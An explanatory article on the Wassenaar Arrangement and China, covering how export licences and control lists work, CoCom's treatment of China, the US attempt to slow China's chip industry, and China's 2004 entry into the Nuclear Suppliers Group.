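# China and the Wassenaar Arrangement

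## How export control regimes and the Wassenaar Arrangement work

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and civilian goods with military uses their exporters should need government permission to sell abroad. It is named after the Dutch town where its founders agreed to set it up in December 1995, and it has operated from Vienna since 1996. Its members include the United States, Russia, India, Japan and every European Union country except Cyprus, but not China. The Chinese government says certain countries want to turn the Arrangement and similar groups into a new CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist states from 1949 to 1994. Whether that charge is fair depends on how the Arrangement itself affects Chinese buyers and what national governments do independently.

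### Licences and dual-use items

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular customer abroad, and the exporter has to apply for it before shipping. According to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a chapter the Arrangement's secretariat wrote for the World Trade Organization, officials may weigh the destination country, the security situation in its region, the sensitivity of the item, the user's credentials and the stated use. Most applications probably succeed. *Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) explains that the system exists so that a government can still stop a sale when circumstances change.

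Dual-use items are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses, which makes them harder to classify than plainly military items such as tanks and torpedoes. For example, a thermal camera can detect a heat leak in a roof or a soldier at night.

In June 2026 SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguished export controls from sanctions. Controls traditionally apply to all recipients and serve non-proliferation or international security, while sanctions target a single state or buyer to change its behaviour. SIPRI adds that the distinction has become increasingly blurred, and much of the argument about China is about whether a given measure is a control or a sanction.

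### The four regimes

One country's export controls achieve little if another country sells the same thing, so groups of supplier states have formed four export control regimes. These are informal bodies without a binding treaty. Their members agree by consensus on lists of items and guidelines for exporting them.

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), formed in 1975, covers nuclear material, equipment and technology. Its members may not transfer the core nuclear items to a state without nuclear weapons unless that state accepts international safeguards on all its nuclear activities. China joined in 2004.
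- The Australia Group dates from 1985 and covers items that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Fifteen states founded it, mainly in response to the use of chemical weapons in the Iran-Iraq war. For its fortieth anniversary meeting the Australia Group (2025) brought together 42 countries and the European Union.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), from 1987, covers missiles and drones capable of delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Its top category starts at systems that can carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres.
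- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and the dual-use items related to them.

(The Wassenaar secretariat counts five regimes, because it includes the Zangger Committee, an older and narrower group of nuclear exporters.)

Wassenaar's purpose is vaguer than that of the other three regimes, which try to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. States have no comparable agreement to stop the spread of fighter aircraft or radars, which they lawfully trade all the time, and Evans points out that members often do not all share the same concern about the spread of conventional technology. Wassenaar aims to promote "transparency and greater responsibility" in this trade and so prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms. It leaves members to work out which accumulations are destabilising, and in whose hands.

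### The two lists and how they change

The Munitions List has 22 categories, ranging from small arms and ammunition to warships, and includes related software and production equipment. Most entries apply only to items specially designed for military use.

The Dual-Use List contains more than 1,000 items, in categories such as electronics, computers, lasers and sensors, navigation and aerospace, and defines them by technical measurements. A product that meets the description needs a licence whatever its intended use. To qualify for the list, an item should be a major or key element in a country's ability to develop, produce, use or improve its own military capabilities. Members also consider four criteria from the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015): whether buyers can get the item from non-members, whether governments can effectively control its export, whether experts can specify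 it clearly, and whether another regime already covers it. The first criterion complicates controls that affect China, because the case for listing an item weakens as Chinese companies make and sell more of it.

Two subsets of the Dual-Use List, the Sensitive List and the Very Sensitive List, carry heavier reporting duties. The Very Sensitive List covers items such as stealth materials and equipment for detecting submarines.

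A change to the lists takes at least a year. Only a member state can propose one, though the idea may come from a defence ministry, a confused licensing officer or a company that is losing orders to foreign competitors. In Evans's account, the state fills in a form with thirteen headings, including the proposed wording, the technical justification and foreign availability, and usually circulates it in early March. Government specialists then review the proposals in the Experts Group. They form working groups on the difficult ones, poll each state's position, negotiate over the summer and meet again in the autumn. Whatever they agree goes to the plenary, the annual meeting of all members, usually held in December. When Evans wrote, members made roughly 60 proposals in an average year. A state can resubmit a failed proposal, but by an unspoken rule it must withdraw and rework it after three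 years.

The plenary decides by consensus, so a single state can stop a new entry. Evans reports that several states have blocked every change in a given year to make a larger political point. More recently, according to SIPRI, Russia has vetoed new items, and several major proposals have failed since 2022. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, reports that in 2024 members were controlling quantum computing technology nationally because the Arrangement had reached no consensus on it. The profile also lists the lack of a veto over list revisions as a difference from CoCom, which cannot be right as a description of the rules, since the founding document requires consensus for all decisions.

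Members still agree on smaller changes. The 29th plenary met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 and updated the entries on lasers, imaging sensors and cameras, and seabed surveying equipment, among others. It also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision systems that members no longer considered militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The University of Liège's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025) noted that the new lists appeared on 5 December. The next plenary, which marks the Arrangement's thirtieth anniversary, is due in December 2026.

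Even then, an entry doesn't bind exporters until governments write it into their own law. In the European Union, this requires translation into 24 languages, according to the French agency Expertise France. The Commission did not announce the EU update reflecting the 2025 decisions until September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Such delays are a handicap when technology changes quickly. In the 1990s, a proposal on computers took about two years to become national controls. Computer performance was likely to double in that time, so members had to guess what threshold would be appropriate when the controls took effect.

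### Who decides on a sale, and what members report

The members agree to require a licence for each item they list, but they are not obliged to refuse it. Under the Initial Elements, the 1996 founding document, the decision to allow or deny a transfer is the "sole responsibility" of each state, which acts under its own laws and policies. Russia and Ukraine treat the Dual-Use List only as a reference list.

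What the members owe one another is mostly information, and the duties cover sales to non-members only.

| Items | What a member reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional arms in eight categories, from tanks to small arms | Deliveries, with the quantity and the recipient state, and in most cases the model | Every six months |
| Dual-Use List | Licences refused, in aggregate | Twice a year |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Each licence refused, with the buyer, the stated use and the reason | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 |
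| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Licences granted or transfers made, in aggregate | Twice a year |
| Sensitive and Very Sensitive Lists | Approval of a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years | Preferably within 30 days, at most 60 |

Specialists call the case in the last row an undercut. The Initial Elements permit it. One state's notice of refusal does not oblige others to refuse, and a state that undercuts another only has to disclose it, in confidence, within two months. A member that dislikes a sale can ask about it through diplomatic channels or raise it in Vienna, but cannot block it. CoCom members could veto one another's proposed exports, and the Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, lists this power among the main differences between the two bodies. The founders of Wassenaar gave no member a veto because they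 left licensing entirely to national governments.

Any Wassenaar member can veto the addition of an item to the control list, but the other members cannot veto that member's sale of a listed item to China, even if they all object. They also cannot punish the sale under the Arrangement's rules, because the rules are not backed by a treaty and there is no formal mechanism to enforce compliance.

### A thermal camera for a Chinese factory

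Suppose that a factory in Suzhou orders twenty thermal cameras from a French manufacturer, to watch for overheating on its production line.

The manufacturer first has to find out whether the cameras are on the list, which defines them by technical features, so looking up "infrared camera" is not enough. In the EU wording that Evans quoted in 2014, the entry covers imaging cameras containing a two-dimensional array of detectors based on microbolometer material (which senses heat), where the individual elements respond to wavelengths from 8,000 to 14,000 nanometres. An exporter today would need the current text, since the 2025 plenary revised the camera entries. The company forms a view on whether its product fits the description, the licensing officer makes the decision, and a customs official checks the goods against the licence at the border.

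Say the cameras match. The company now needs a licence, and with that the list has done its work.

The rest follows French procedure, for which the members have agreed some non-binding guidance. The Wassenaar Arrangement advises companies to be suspicious of a customer who turns down the usual installation and training, orders far too many spare parts or offers to pay in cash. The application identifies the exporter, the buyer and the end user, describes the cameras, and includes a certificate in which the end user states what they are for. French officials check whether this account is plausible. They ask whether a plant of this kind needs twenty cameras of this quality, and who else is involved in the deal. In a sensitive case, they may consult the intelligence services, check that the factory exists and has a genuine need, or seek a formal assurance from the Chinese government that the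 cameras will not be put to certain uses.

They should also look at earlier refusals. If Japan turned down the same buyer a year ago, and the camera is on the Sensitive List, the French will have a notice with the buyer's name and address, the stated use and Japan's reason for refusing. For an item on the ordinary Dual-Use List, the notice may leave out the buyer's name and give little more than the destination, item, quantity and reason. Japan's refusal does not bind France in either case.

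France then decides whether to allow the sale. The Initial Elements name no country to which members must refuse sales, and they have no rule on how to treat a civilian factory in a country whose army might also want the cameras. One government may think the risk of diversion acceptable and attach a condition, such as a certificate of delivery, while another may refuse the same application. If France approves the sale, it can inspect the cameras in Suzhou later only if the Chinese side agrees. If it refuses, it reports the refusal to the other members, and the factory can try a supplier in Italy or South Korea. The Arrangement itself makes no decision on the sale, so the Chinese government has no ruling from it to appeal.

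France could also have required a licence for a camera that does not meet the agreed description. Evans explains that governments generally accept that their own lists must include every item on the common lists but may also include others. Many of China's objections are to such additions.

### Joining, and staying outside

Membership is formally open to any state that meets the criteria. The members consider whether the applicant produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, whether its national controls take the Wassenaar lists as a reference, and whether its export controls are "fully effective". They also consider its non-proliferation record, including its adherence to the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and to the other regimes' policies, control lists and, where applicable, guidelines. An applicant's conduct on missiles or chemicals can therefore count against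 it.

Members take the admission criteria into account, but meeting them does not entitle a state to join. Since 2014 the Arrangement has encouraged applicants to submit a dossier on their arms industry, laws, licensing practice and penalties, which each member judges at its own discretion. Admission requires consensus, so one member can keep a state out. The Initial Elements set no deadline for an answer and do not require the objector to give reasons. Deliberations are confidential. The chair's statement of December 2025 mentions that members reviewed the progress of current applications but does not name the applicants. India was the last state to join, in December 2017, and membership has stood at 42 since then. Molnár (2026), the head of the secretariat, gave the same figure in August 2026 in *General Debate Statement*.

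A non-member state has no vote on the control lists and no access to the notices about refused sales. It cannot attend as an observer, because the Arrangement has no observer status. The lists and best-practice guides are public, so a non-member can copy them into its own law. The secretariat also holds regular discussions with 45 non-member partner countries, and the Arrangement's outreach in 2008 included China.

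If China joined, other members could still refuse to license sales to it, though a good record inside the group may count in its favour. The regular reports, which cover only non-members, would no longer include sales to China. China could also block new list entries and new applicants, as Russia and the United States can. This power to block makes admitting China a larger step for the existing members than the published criteria suggest.

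## Whether Wassenaar was built against China

The claim that Wassenaar is aimed at China could be about its founding text, what its members jointly intended, or how the United States has used it. Each version needs its own evidence, because one can be true while the others are false. CoCom is the obvious comparison because it had target countries, including China.

### How CoCom treated China

CoCom began work in January 1950. In *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), the US Office of Technology Assessment concluded that its founders had most likely made an unwritten gentlemen's agreement to follow whatever licensing rules they adopted unanimously. The members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and industrial goods with military potential. A company that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country needed an exception. Its government put the request to the other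 members, whose delegates met every week in Paris, and any member could block the sale.

In 1952, during the Korean War, CoCom's members created a separate China Committee, or ChinCom, to run the restrictions on trade with China and North Korea. For some years these were harsher than the restrictions on the Soviet Union, a gap historians call the China differential. There was a China Special List besides the general CoCom list, and officials could use the CIA's *Index to International China Embargo List* to match entries on the two lists. The United States went further and banned all its own trade with China.

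Most of the allies came to dislike the differential. In a 1957 paper the CIA traced the pressure for change mainly to Britain, Japan, France and West Germany, where trading companies wanted the business. Those four governments, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, also objected on principle and wanted to apply the same criteria to China as to the European Soviet bloc. According to Hansard (1957), the record of the British Parliament, the China Committee had met four times by 20 May to discuss American proposals for reorganising the embargo.

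Britain stopped waiting on 30 May, when the Foreign Secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told the House of Commons that Britain would "adopt the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc", as Hansard records. Goods embargoed for both would stay embargoed. Some of the goods embargoed only for China would move to a quota list or a watch list, and others could be traded freely. Lloyd expected most of the other members to follow, and the differential ended that year. CoCom had no treaty and no means of enforcement, so the American veto worked only as long as the allies chose to respect it.

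A milder differential returned in the late 1960s. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025), a history drawn from Japanese, American, Chinese and British archives, describes how CoCom simplified licensing of 42 items for the Soviet Union but not for China, in order to hinder Chinese nuclear testing. The members formally abolished the long-inactive China Committee in January 1972. By March 1975 they had dropped 41 of the 42 items, leaving only computers.

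The sale of one of those computers shows how the veto worked in practice. The French subsidiary of Control Data, an American computer maker, wanted to sell China a powerful machine, the Cyber 172, to process seismic data for offshore oil exploration. It applied for an American licence through its parent company in May 1975, and France also needed CoCom's consent. Washington neither approved nor refused. The French government pressed for a decision in September, but the two sides could not agree on how to prevent military use of the computer, since the Chinese would not accept on-site inspections. Control Data eventually offered to station someone at the site for eighteen months, and the Chinese importer agreed in principle but did not grant unrestricted access to the computer. The United States withdrew its objection in October 1976, seventeen months after the application.

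After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States wanted China as a counterweight. In March 1980 it proposed that CoCom should favour China over the Soviet Union, and the other members agreed. Two years later, Gong reports, Washington and Tokyo approved selling China two computers sophisticated enough to help with nuclear development. The Cox Report, by a committee of the U.S. House of Representatives, says that from 1981 China had access to higher levels of technology than the Soviet Union did.

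After the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, CoCom members stopped loosening controls specifically for China, and the United States suspended arms trade and military exchanges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China*. But they did not go back to an embargo. When the George H. W. Bush administration proposed easing computer sales to Eastern Europe, it measured the new limits against the "China Green Line", the more generous limits that already applied to China, according to a White House statement held by The American Presidency Project. In September 1991 the members halved the number of high-technology goods that needed special licences. The Christian Science Monitor's *China Reaps High-Tech Imports, Though Rights Abuses Continue* reported that this eased sales to China too.

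By 1992 the United States wanted to end China's preferential position. A briefing by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office (1992) describes an American proposal to give the former Soviet republics better terms than China. British officials thought the motive was political rather than strategic, and they worried about the effect on Hong Kong, which was due to return to China in 1997.

CoCom's treatment of China therefore depended heavily on how the United States viewed the Soviet Union. By CoCom's last years, China was still formally a target but enjoyed better terms than the Soviet Union in several areas. The 1992 proposal is the best sign from before the Wassenaar talks that the United States was starting to see China as the bigger problem.

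### Why Russia got in and China did not

In November 1993 the CoCom members agreed to disband the committee and to let each government decide on its own exports from January 1994. They closed it at the end of March, before a successor was ready. In *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls*, a briefing for the US Congress, Grimmett (2006) reports that the Clinton administration first imagined a broad agreement that would include the countries CoCom had embargoed. Taken literally, that meant China as well as Russia.

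The American worry at the time was Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had bought arms, chiefly from Russia and France, and industrial equipment from around the world. CoCom did not restrict these sales because it covered only sales to communist countries. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement*, his testimony to the US Senate as under secretary of commerce for export controls, Reinsch (2000) presented the new regime as a response to this gap.

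Washington wanted to target four "countries of concern": Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Most of the other governments in the talks preferred to state a general aim of security and stability and let each member choose its own targets. They disagreed about whether to name those four countries, not about China.

Russia was a former target, but it was also a large arms exporter with much of the technology the new group hoped to control. At a summit in Moscow in January 1994, it announced that it wanted to join. That spring the State Department said it would oppose Russian membership for as long as Russia sold weapons to Iran, and a Russian decision to sell Iran nuclear power reactors worsened the dispute. By early 1995 the talks were deadlocked because the United States would not admit Russia and other CoCom members would not start without it. Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime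 minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, settled the dispute in June 1995. Russia agreed to sign no new weapons contracts with Iran and to sell it no nuclear reprocessing equipment, and it joined as a founding member that December.

China was not invited. According to Grimmett, Clinton administration officials said this was because the United States and its allies were concerned about Chinese arms exports to Iran and Pakistan, and because China fell short of the membership criteria in other ways. The criteria included a "responsible" policy towards the four countries of concern.

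The official objection was to what China sold, not to what it might buy. That explanation deserves some suspicion because it comes from the officials who kept China out. Russia's sales were open to a very similar objection, yet the United States negotiated until Russia gave a promise. Grimmett records no comparable effort with China. The most likely explanation is that other governments made Russian membership a condition of starting the arrangement, and China had no such backers.

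American officials still said they wanted China to join. John Holum, the State Department's senior adviser on arms control, told a Senate hearing on 12 April 2000 that China was "certainly not qualified now" (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, 2000). But he thought its membership would serve American interests, because it would put China under the same constraints as other suppliers. The Commerce Department had hosted two training sessions for Chinese export control officials the year before.

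The committee's chairman, Senator Fred Thompson, did not consider Chinese membership even a distant prospect. He said China did not meet the requirements because it lacked adequate controls, did not adhere to the existing non-proliferation regimes and did not have a responsible policy towards the rogue states. Holum did not dispute these points, but answered that China's record was mixed and that nobody could solve the proliferation problem without China.

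The conditions for membership were demanding, but China could in principle have met them by changing its own exports. A pretext for shutting out a rival would more likely have set conditions the rival could never meet. Exclusion still put China at a disadvantage as a buyer, since members had to report on sales to China but not on sales to Russia.

### The promise in the founding text

Under the Initial Elements of July 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". It also must not impede genuine civilian trade or interfere with a state's right to acquire legitimate means of self-defence. The Arrangement's current description of itself repeats the quoted commitment in almost the same words.

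The text of Wassenaar is therefore not aimed at China, but the clause is weak evidence about anything beyond the text. A nearby paragraph allows members to cooperate against military purchases by any state whose behaviour "is, or becomes, a cause for serious concern" to them. The members immediately applied this to Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. Holum told the Senate both that no country was an explicit target and that members broadly agreed they should not sell arms or sensitive dual-use goods to the armed forces of these four countries.

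The group thus informally targeted four states, although it had promised not to target any. The text would be the same if the members had reached a similar understanding about China, so the question is whether they did.

Even the understanding on the four countries was fragile. Reinsch said it was increasingly under pressure, and a Russian representative told American auditors that his government considered Iran a "normal country" for export control purposes. Members who disagreed about Iran were unlikely to have secretly agreed on China, a far more valuable customer.

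### What the other members wanted

Reinsch told the Senate that the allies had consistently said to Washington that China was not a target of the regime, and that many of them wanted it to join. He said the most advanced industrial economies in the group saw China as "an important market, not a threat" and intended to serve that market whatever the United States did.

He said that in recent years the United States had approved the sale of two five-axis machine tools to China, while its Wassenaar partners had approved more than twenty. These tools can cut complicated shapes such as those in aircraft parts. Japan, the Netherlands and Germany had told Washington that they would sell chip-making equipment to China even if American companies could not. For Project 909, a Chinese chip venture, Japan approved the most advanced equipment before the United States had finished debating whether its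 own companies could apply for a licence.

Reinsch had reason to stress all this, since he was defending the administration against senators who thought it was too lax, and allied sales made strict American controls look pointless. In other testimony, which the US government summarised in *Commerce Under Sec. Reinsch on China Export Controls*, he also complained that some people in Congress and the media had already decided to treat China as the United States had once treated the Soviet Union.

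His critics wanted a regime aimed at China and complained that they did not have one. They did not claim that the allies secretly agreed with them. Frank Gaffney, president of the Center for Security Policy, a hawkish think tank, told the same hearing that export controls should focus on China and Russia, and he regarded many of the allies as unreliable. At a U.S. House hearing, the opening speaker cited a "resurgent China" as one reason to upgrade Wassenaar.

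The consensus rule is another argument against a shared intent to hold China back. Membership would have given China a veto over the control lists, yet by Reinsch's account many members wanted it to join. They would hardly have wanted that if they had hoped to use the lists against China.

The members did share a worry about Chinese arms exports, and that is as far as the evidence for a common purpose goes.

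### How the United States tried to use it

The United States did have its own policy on Chinese technology. The fullest evidence is in *Export Controls* (2002), a study of China's semiconductor industry by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. Senator Thompson requested the study, for which auditors spoke to more than 170 people in government, industry and universities and visited chip plants in China.

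They measured progress by feature size, the size of the components on a chip. Smaller components are better, and each step down in size counts as a new generation.

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 |
| 1994–95 | 3 | 0.35 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2001–02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The gap had shrunk from between seven and ten years to two years or less. Foreign companies were responsible for much of this. Of China's eight newest major plants, five were joint ventures and three were wholly foreign-funded. The Defense Department disputed how far China had advanced, but it relied partly on a study that used 1997 data, while GAO had collected its own data in 2001.

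Two senior American officials told GAO in March 2001 that the government used export controls to keep China's chip industry at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the commercial state of the art. This aim appeared nowhere in the regulations. When GAO put it in a draft, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State denied that it was policy. But Commerce wrote in its detailed comments that it did limit certain exports to technology two generations behind. GAO kept the finding and called it a practice rather than a policy, which seems fair.

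The practice wasn't applied very strictly. From 1997 to 2000 the government reviewed licence applications for nearly $1.6 billion of chip-making equipment and materials for China, and denied about half of one per cent by value. American officials had not once checked in five years how Chinese buyers were using American chip-making equipment. The written policy was to approve most sales, but to review for longer or refuse items that would contribute directly and significantly to a few military fields, such as anti-submarine warfare and air superiority.

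Wassenaar added very little to this effort. GAO found that the United States was the only member concerned about China's purchases of chip-making equipment. European, Japanese and American authorities were licensing equipment at least two generations more advanced than the 0.50-micron threshold on the Wassenaar list.

An American refusal could do little to keep equipment from China. In May 1998 the Commerce Department refused the American company Emcore a licence to sell a machine to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute. The machine deposits thin layers of material to make specialised chips, some of them for missiles and satellites, and the United States feared military use. The institute bought an equivalent machine from Aixtron, a German company. This was the only type of chip-making equipment on Wassenaar's Sensitive List, but the German sale broke no rule. The United States sent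 Germany a formal diplomatic protest.

The United States was able to hold up a French computer for seventeen months in 1975, but in 1998 it could only complain about a German machine.

Other cases suggest the same, with less certainty. At the Institute of Semiconductors in Beijing, GAO auditors saw arsine and phosphine, two gases used in chip production that the United States had refused to sell there. An official at the institute said they came from European and Japanese companies. GAO did not verify this, and noted that the Commerce Department had charged a company with illegally exporting such chemicals to China. In 2001 a Shanghai chipmaker tired of waiting for an American licence and bought a Swedish machine for making chip patterns instead. The Commerce Department later approved the sale of a more advanced American model to the same customer.

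The United States tried to strengthen the regime at the December 1999 plenary by proposing a rule that would have banned members from making sales that another member had refused. The rule would have stopped Aixtron. But it would have applied to sales to every non-member, and Holum explained the American proposals mainly in terms of terrorism, dangerous dual-use exports and rogue states. Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked the proposals.

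The claim that the United States used Wassenaar against China is partly true. Washington wanted to slow China's progress in chips and pressed its Wassenaar partners to help. It mostly failed, at least in the first six years, because the Arrangement gave it no way to compel them. GAO concluded that Wassenaar had not affected China's ability to obtain chip-making equipment. That finding covers one industry and does not extend to weapons, but an American effort to use the regime against China should have been easiest to see in that industry. Smaller groups of allies, working outside the Arrangement, have imposed most of the tighter controls since 2022.

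### What carried over from CoCom

Beijing's later charge that others want to build a "new CoCom" depends partly on how much of the old one survived.

| | CoCom in its last years | Wassenaar in July 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia | The same 17 and 16 others, including Russia, Ukraine, Sweden and South Korea |
| Destinations | Communist states | All non-members |
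| Targets | The Soviet bloc and China | None by name; an informal understanding on four states |
| Decision on a sale | All members, any of which could veto it | The exporting government |
| Dual-use list | Drawn up to hold back the Soviet Union | Largely inherited |

The veto was the most important loss. Holum told the senators he believed the United States had never actively proposed one for Wassenaar, because consultations had shown it was hopeless. Reinsch then corrected him on advice from his staff, saying that the United States had repeatedly proposed a veto in various forms in 1993 and 1994 and that the other countries had rejected it every time.

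They opposed a veto for two reasons. The Soviet military threat to Europe, which had justified the veto, was gone, and they suspected that Washington would use a veto to make everyone else follow its own sanctions, such as those on Cuba and Iran. Reinsch added that Americans should be cautious about wanting a veto, since it would also let Russia block American arms sales to partners in Asia and the Middle East.

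Some CoCom habits survived in Wassenaar. The United States was still the strictest member, as it had been over China in 1957, and its allies still suspected that security arguments concealed commercial ones. Reinsch said Wassenaar had inherited this mistrust from the CoCom years, when all parties had at times accused one another of taking positions that had more to do with local business than with security.

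The control list is the strongest evidence for continuity with CoCom. During two and a half years of talks, the United States made sure its allies kept controlling the items on the CoCom lists, and those lists became the basis of Wassenaar's. Reinsch told the Senate that the members had originally chosen the goods to stop the Soviet Union from improving its weapons and high-tech industries, and that the list was out of date.

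The list was also hard to shorten, because removing an entry takes consensus, as adding one does. Even so, half of the changes members adopted for chip-making equipment and materials between 1997 and 2000 relaxed or removed a control, while a third added one. But in 2001, according to a report to the U.S. House of Representatives, a majority wanted to remove all controls on general-purpose microprocessors and could not get everyone to agree. A minority could therefore keep a Cold War licence requirement in place for China even when most members saw no need for it.

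Holum told the senators that CoCom's targets were now members of Wassenaar, trading partners, friends and in some cases treaty allies. This was true of Russia, Poland, Hungary and most of the others. China was also a trading partner, but it was the largest of the former targets still outside Wassenaar.

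## China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the only one of the four export control regimes that China has joined. For decades before that, China had opposed the nuclear order that the group supports. Its change of position, and American support for its application, are the best evidence of when China will join such a regime and when the existing members will admit it.

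### From critic to treaty member

China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. *Mapping China's Place in Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (Zhao 2013) recounts that the Chinese government then issued a statement attacking the nuclear monopoly of the United States and the Soviet Union and defending China's right to build such weapons. The government also argued that a Chinese bomb would help eliminate all nuclear weapons. Chinese policy kept this tone for about twenty years.

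China did little to control its exports in the late 1970s and 1980s. *Putting Reins on the Dragon* (West 2007) describes China as a poor country that needed foreign capital quickly. Its customers for unconventional weapons and equipment included Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Pakistan. The few controls were mostly internal procedures. According to *Chasing the Dragon*, a RAND Corporation study (Medeiros 2005), these were as opaque to the Chinese as to foreigners.

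China joined the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, in 1984. On 9 March 1992 it acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Although China had criticised the nuclear monopoly in 1964, it joined the treaty as one of five recognised nuclear-weapon states, which may keep their weapons. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections to verify that they comply.

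The treaty does not ban peaceful nuclear trade, and joining it did not immediately change what Chinese companies sold. Between late 1994 and mid-1995, a Chinese state-owned company supplied Pakistan with ring magnets for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. It reportedly sent 5,000 magnets, worth about $70,000, to a laboratory that was not under inspection (Kan, 2011, *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*). The Clinton administration considered sanctions but dropped them in May 1996, when China promised to assist only nuclear facilities that the IAEA inspects.

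### The Zangger Committee first

John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, gave the fullest account of what happened next. He testified on 18 May 2004 at a House Committee on International Relations hearing, *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004). Wolf described the negotiations in useful detail, but his judgements need some caution because he was defending his government's decision to support China.

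The United States and China initialled an agreement on civilian nuclear cooperation in July 1985. American exports under it could not begin until the president made the required certifications about China's non-proliferation policy, and for years no president did. By 1994 American officials thought China was becoming more serious about non-proliferation. In negotiations that began in earnest in the spring of 1995, they offered to put the agreement into effect if China took several steps, including joining either the NSG or the narrower Zangger Committee, which dates from 1971 and interprets the export rules of the NPT.

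China chose the Zangger Committee over the Nuclear Suppliers Group and joined it on 16 October 1997. According to Wolf, the obvious reason was that China was building a nuclear power reactor at Chashma in Pakistan, and the two groups have different rules about customers like Pakistan.

The NSG's export rules are stricter than the Zangger rules. Under the Zangger rules, a member may sell fuel or equipment for a reactor that inspectors visit, because they can check that the goods stay there, even if the buyer also has a plant closed to inspectors that makes material for bombs. The NSG has required buyers to open all their nuclear activities to inspection since 1992, according to USINFO (2004), a US government information service. This requirement, known as "full-scope safeguards", exempts only the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Pakistan has nuclear weapons but counts as a non-nuclear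 state under the rule, and it has never opened its whole programme. If China had joined the NSG in 1997, it would have had to rely on an exemption for existing contracts to finish the reactor it was building in Pakistan.

The Zangger Committee was the easier choice, but China went further than the committee's rules required. Its nuclear export regulations of September 1997 included a control list that matched the NSG's in substance. American negotiators also wanted a list of dual-use nuclear items before a summit that October, but the Chinese said drafting one would take too long. Wolf's colleague Dick Stratford suggested using the NSG's list, which the IAEA had already published in Chinese. The Chinese replied that they could not slavishly copy others. Wolf said the list they issued the following year had the same entries and indentations as the NSG's.

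China also promised in October 1997 not to start any new nuclear cooperation with Iran. By the time it applied to join the NSG, it had been using the group's lists for more than five years without having a vote on them.

### The application and its conditions

Wolf chaired the NSG in 2002, when China was already asking how the group treated contracts that a new member had signed before joining. Chinese officials asked again in Vienna in the autumn of 2003. By then the members had agreed at their annual meeting in Busan, South Korea, to pursue Chinese membership over the following year.

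China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004, the date given in Kerr and Boese's *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups*. Kan dates the application to May, but a *Fact Sheet* (2004) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, dated 27 April, already lists it under January.

In its letters to the NSG and the IAEA, China committed to following the group's guidelines and both its control lists once admitted. It would have to require buyers to accept inspections, physically protect nuclear material, and obtain Chinese consent before passing the goods on to a third country. Most of this was close to existing Chinese policy. The foreign ministry's fact sheet lists three principles for nuclear exports: peaceful use, acceptance of IAEA safeguards, and no retransfer without Chinese approval.

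China's main concession was to require full-scope safeguards. Under its earlier principles, a buyer had to open only the facility that received the goods to inspection. China said it would amend its law to require inspection of all the buyer's nuclear facilities, and would issue a government decree in the meantime if the amendment took too long.

The NSG's chairman wrote to members on 22 March that China had taken all the steps needed for them to consider its application. By mid-May, 30 of the 40 members had replied. Nine, including the United States and Russia, were in favour. The other 21 were European Union countries that wanted to discuss China together with three other applicants, Estonia, Lithuania and Malta, because Russia was hesitant about the two Baltic states. In Wolf's account, nobody objected to China itself.

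The objections to China's entry came from the US Congress. On 4 May, three weeks before the members were due to decide, China agreed to supply Pakistan with a second reactor at Chashma. Boese reports in *Congress Questions U.S. Support for China Joining Nuclear Group* that legislators of both parties cited the deal. Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the House committee, called China one of the "principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology. Tom Lantos, its senior Democrat, wanted a complete written description of the Pakistan contract before China joined, to prevent anyone from later justifying more sales as "follow on contracts".

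The deal broke the full-scope rule, but the NSG lets a new member complete contracts it signed before joining, known as "grandfathered" contracts. Gary Ackerman, another Democrat, asked Wolf whether he had seen the contract. Wolf had not, and he was not aware that his government had asked for it. The government had asked for "full information" about Chashma-2 and any other projects China wanted to exempt, but as far as Wolf knew, it had not yet received an answer. Ackerman compared this to letting someone into your house on a warrant you have not seen.

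Wolf replied that Ackerman overestimated the United States' power to stop the sale or even to inspect a commercial contract. He also refused to make membership depend on better Chinese control of missile and chemical exports, which had caused most of the recent American sanctions. He thought such a late demand would have ended nuclear cooperation without achieving anything on missile and chemical exports.

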